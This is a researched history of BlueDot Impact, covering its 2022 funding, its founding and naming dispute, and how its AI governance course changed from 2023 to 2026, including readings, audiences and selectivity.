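Funding for BlueDot Impact came before the organisation was founded. Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for grants recommended by Open Philanthropy, lists a $2,009,000 grant to BlueDot Impact for general support, as part of Open Philanthropy's work on growing the effective altruism community. The grant's page is undated, but Open Philanthropy referred to its "June 2022 support" when describing a later, smaller grant. At the exchange rate of the time, $2,009,000 was about £1.6 million, enough to run the 2022 alignment track around ten times.

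Bernardi and BlueDot Impact both date the founding to August 2022, two months after the grant. The organisers must therefore have decided to leave EA Cambridge, or at least planned for it, by early summer. Bernardi still wrote the advertisement of 26 August on behalf of the AGI Safety Fundamentals programme and did not mention BlueDot Impact in it.

One likely reason is that the name was not settled. A biosecurity project was already called BlueDot, and Erwan's team was in talks with it in August and September. When Erwan announced BlueDot Impact on the forum, the first commenter asked why the team had kept the name despite the clash.

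Erwan replied that the team did not expect serious problems. He said that advisers inside and outside biosecurity had considered the matter. The new organisation would always use its full name, "BlueDot Impact", and its branding looked very different. Its courses, such as AGISF, were also better known to the public than the organisation. Erwan had been thinking about alternative names since summer 2021, and the people the team surveyed had overwhelmingly preferred this one.

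A commenter then asked whether the other BlueDot had been happy with the outcome, or whether Erwan's team had gone ahead even though it was not. The question was fair, because Erwan had written only that the two sides had discussed the clash and that the team "ultimately decided to move forward", which could describe either case. Erwan did not answer. Another person, who knew both organisations through work in biosecurity, was "a little annoyed".

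The announcement was probably published between October and mid-December 2022. In a reply, Erwan looked back on September "of this year", and the announcement invited readers to register interest in future rounds, which would have been strange once applications were open. Applications for the next alignment course opened on 13 December. In BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, the organisers told applicants that the same team was running the course, "now under a new project called BlueDot Impact".

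"Project" was accurate, since BlueDot Impact was not yet a company. The official register of British companies lists BlueDot Impact Ltd as incorporated on 27 June 2023 (Companies House, *Company Overview for BLUEDOT IMPACT LTD (14964572)*). Idealist's undated profile *Effective Ventures* includes BlueDot Impact among the projects that Effective Ventures, a pair of charities, one British and one American, sponsored and helped to run. Effective Ventures may have been BlueDot Impact's legal home during those first ten months.

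## The governance course under BlueDot Impact, 2023 to 2026

BlueDot Impact ran its first governance course from July to September 2023, later than it had planned. The course kept the outline of the Cambridge track, but the organisers described it as new. By 2026 they had replaced it with a shorter and much more selective course.

### From "early 2023" to July

When BlueDot Impact advertised its February 2023 alignment course, it wrote that it would also run an AI governance course "in early 2023". Later in the same advertisement, it said only that applications would open by then.

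The governance course probably did not run in the first half of 2023. That June, BlueDot Impact introduced itself as a project founded by members of the team behind "the course's previous iteration", which makes sense only if the previous round was the one in Cambridge. In its review of 2023, BlueDot Impact mentioned an alignment course in February and a pandemics course in October, but no governance course early in the year. The only hint of one is an undated forum comment in which Bernardi promised "another governance course in the next week". He most likely wrote it just before the June announcement and said "another" because of the 2022 track.

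The organisers did not explain the delay. At the start of 2023 they could launch a course only every four or five months, so after the February alignment course they could not have launched another much before July.

The July start fits BlueDot Impact's published timeline, which places its expansion into governance in 2023. In a 2025 post, BlueDot Impact wrote less precisely that it had added governance and biosecurity "by late 2024", which also fits.

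But BlueDot Impact's timeline is not limited to the company's own history. It also lists a "first AI safety course" in 2022, which is almost certainly the EA Cambridge round, because the first alignment course BlueDot Impact advertised under its own name began in February 2023. The timeline seems to include that round's alignment track but omit the governance track that ran alongside it.

This is probably careless summarising, since the whole history takes up six short entries and the organisers had openly mentioned the earlier round in June 2023. But it could lead a reader who sees only the timeline to assume that the governance course was a response to ChatGPT, when the organisers had released an eight-week governance curriculum a year before ChatGPT came out.

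### How the July course worked

The course had eight weeks of reading and online discussion, then a four-week project. *AI Governance Course*, the 2021 launch post, had described the same two parts but estimated two to four hours of work a week. The new estimate was about five hours: up to two hours of reading, an hour and a half of discussion and an hour of questions to an expert. Participants in summer 2021 had reported a similar weekly total.

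BlueDot Impact planned to group participants by policy expertise. It had grouped participants in the February alignment course by machine learning experience and knowledge of AI safety, much as Erwan had in 2021. Under this plan, an experienced civil servant who could not program would join a cohort of others who worked in policy.

The organisers had three kinds of applicant in mind: people with policy experience, people with a technical background who wanted to use it in governance, and students or others early in their careers. They expected at least a quarter of participants to fit none of these descriptions. They warned that they would not have room for everyone. One applicant later commented on the announcement to complain that they had heard nothing for a month.

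People without a place on the course could read the curriculum alone or with friends. Tiago, who was starting an unofficial group that June, planned to work through the introductory alignment course, then governance, then a more advanced alignment course. By the end of the year, BlueDot Impact estimated that more than 100 local groups were using its curricula.

### What participants read

A personal website still hosts a reading list titled *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*. The site's owner marked one text as a personal addition, and the rest appears to be the official course reading.

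| Week | Subject | Reading time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction to machine learning | 100 |
| 2 | Potential catastrophic risks from AI | 80 |
| 3 | Challenges in achieving AI safety | 80 |
| 4 | AI standards and regulations | 100 |
| 5 | Closing regulatory gaps through non-proliferation | 100 |
| 6 | Closing regulatory gaps through international agreements | 100 |
| 7 | Additional proposals | 60 |
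| 8 | Career advice | 75 |

The first three weeks, more than a third of the taught course, covered the technical background and the reasons for concern. Participants watched videos on how neural networks learn and read a short introduction to machine learning by Ngo. They then read about systems that follow their instructions literally but defeat the purpose, and about why it is hard to measure whether an AI system is safe. The course therefore kept a fair amount of the alignment argument.

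Week 4 dealt with rules for AI developers. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposed safety standards for the most capable models, reporting requirements, and ways to enforce them. Another paper, by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, was about testing models for dangerous abilities. But a country's rules may not apply to developers abroad, and weeks 5 and 6 covered two responses to that problem.

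One response was non-proliferation, which means limiting who can get the means to build dangerous systems. The readings concentrated on AI chips, because training a leading model takes many of them and few companies can make them. Lennart Heim's introduction to compute governance explained how governments might use this. The other response was international agreement, which raises the problem of detecting cheating. Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips keep records of what they had been used to train, so that inspectors could check those records. Participants also read about earlier agreements on other technologies.

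Week 7 gathered proposals that did not fit elsewhere, including Katja Grace's case for considering whether to slow AI down and Luke Muehlhauser's twelve ideas for American policy. It also included Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda, probably the one that a participant in summer 2021 had complained about. In the new course, participants reached the agenda's open questions only after six weeks of other material.

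The last week had separate career guides for the United States, Europe, work related to China, strategy research, and technical work in governance.

Not counting the optional text and the personal addition, the eight weeks have 40 entries, 19 of which date from 2023. The field was moving fast, and nearly half of these entries did not yet exist in early 2022. Too little of the 2022 reading list is known for a closer comparison.

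Eleven entries carry the name of BlueDot Impact or AI Safety Fundamentals. Ngo had relied on existing texts, but Bernardi later explained that the organisers often found no paper on an idea they wanted to teach. Six of the eleven entries are dated 2022, so the "new" course may well have reused material from the Cambridge track, though the organisers could also have written those six after they left.

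The readings came from a fairly narrow set of authors. Three were by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and Muehlhauser worked there too. Both were prominent in the field, so it would have been odd to leave them out. But Open Philanthropy was also funding the course, and judging by the titles, none of the readings seems to argue that the risks are exaggerated.

The project phase also had some set reading. One track, on field-building, started with lessons from public health and an overview of who was working on AI governance. Participants in February's alignment course had received less guidance for their projects, which BlueDot Impact admitted had been "totally unstructured and not helpful".

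### From "AGI" to "AI"

In the June announcement, the organisers also said they had renamed the website from AGI Safety Fundamentals to AI Safety Fundamentals. They promised a post within a week to explain why. BlueDot Impact does not give a reason in its later accounts of its history.

There are plausible reasons for the change from "AGI" to "AI". Ministers and newspapers used the word "AI", and the organisers now wanted policy professionals on the course. Much of the reading was also about chips, standards and treaties, which matter whether or not anyone builds an AGI. If BlueDot Impact was trying to avoid the term "AGI", it had stopped by 2025, when it announced a course called AGI Strategy.

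BlueDot Impact eventually dropped the new name too. When it had trained 3,500 people, it decided to move its courses to a single website under its own name. Keeping several sites had meant copying every technical change from one to another, and many students were taking both AI and biosecurity courses.

### Teaching policymakers

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Shortly before the summit, Bernardi wrote that BlueDot Impact's latest project was educating the UK policymakers responsible for AI regulation. He expected the summit to discuss testing models before release and creating new international institutions, both topics in the summer's readings.

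The size of this project is unclear. Bernardi did not name a department or give a number of officials, and BlueDot Impact's review of the year mentions only "training materials on AI safety for UK policymakers", which could mean a series of classes or a few documents. Nothing suggests that the project affected what happened at the summit.

There is slightly better evidence that the ordinary courses reached government. On BlueDot Impact's page for the 2024 *AI Governance Course*, Matthew Bradbury, a former economist working on AI risk for the UK government, called the course the first step in his AI safety career. The organisers also wrote that top projects had directly influenced government policy, but gave no examples on the page.

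Bernardi moved into policy research, and in early 2024 he held a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). There he worked on a paper with Heim and Anderljung, whose work he had taught the previous summer. The paper, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), argued that restricting the development and spread of AI becomes harder as more developers can build advanced systems, so societies should also prepare to avoid, withstand and repair the harm those systems might do. This goes beyond the 2023 course, which was mostly about controlling who builds which AI systems.

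The date Bernardi left BlueDot Impact is uncertain. His profile for his next fellowship, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, already lists the course as one he "previously ran". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that published his work on AI companions, later called him an independent policy researcher.

### The course becomes more selective

The 2024 version still lasted twelve weeks and took about five hours a week, but the live session was longer and the intended audience somewhat different. The course description listed policymakers first, then policy researchers and technical people. It no longer listed students or people early in their careers, although they could still apply. BlueDot Impact put the cost at roughly £600 per participant, compared with £440 for the 2022 alignment track, and invited participants to pay what they liked at the end.

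BlueDot Impact's *Governance Course*, last updated in April 2025, still covered risks first, then standards and regulation, then foreign policy. The performance of OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, had convinced the organisers that their courses were not comprehensive enough for what was coming. They then interviewed more than 50 experts on AI safety, and in 2025 they announced a larger set of courses based on "defence in depth", the engineering principle of using several independent safeguards in case one fails. Governance would be one of four main tracks, and they advertised for a specialist to design and run it.

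The current course is called Frontier AI Governance, where "frontier" means the most capable AI systems. According to BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance*, it is for technical people exploring governance, professionals in fields such as law, diplomacy and national security, and people considering a career in AI governance. It takes around 40 hours, over either six weeks or six days. That is about as long as the taught part of the 2023 course, but there is no longer a four-week project afterwards.

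The course also starts at a more advanced level. The first unit covers how to evaluate claims about the latest models, including the reports that companies publish on them, instead of using videos to introduce neural networks. Later units compare proposals for governing AI and examine the concentration of power and races between developers.

In early 2026, BlueDot Impact wrote that it was rejecting about 75% of applicants to this course, whereas EA Cambridge had rejected about 24% of applicants to the 2022 alignment track. The organisers thought that most rejected applicants had chosen the wrong course. Some wanted help with corporate compliance, and others were interested in subjects such as bias in hiring software. Successful applicants had already started working on frontier AI governance, could name something specific they needed to learn, and had a plan more detailed than "apply for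 fellowships".

At that time, applicants also had to complete the AGI Strategy course first, which did not guarantee a place. BlueDot Impact has since dropped the requirement, so the rejection rate may have changed.

Choosing people this way makes sense for an organisation that wants its graduates to join the institutions governing AI within months. It also makes the course's effect harder to measure, because someone who is already writing about AI policy and has a plan for the next six months has a good chance of entering the field without the course.

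BlueDot Impact now has 20 staff, most of them in San Francisco and London, and plans to grow to 50 within a year. It has raised $71 million. A little under half came through Open Philanthropy, starting with the $2 million grant of 2022. Open Philanthropy recommended another £300,000 in July 2023, and the next grant was £3.9 million over two years (Open Philanthropy, 2024). The largest of these grants, listed by Good Ventures, was $25.6 million over three years.
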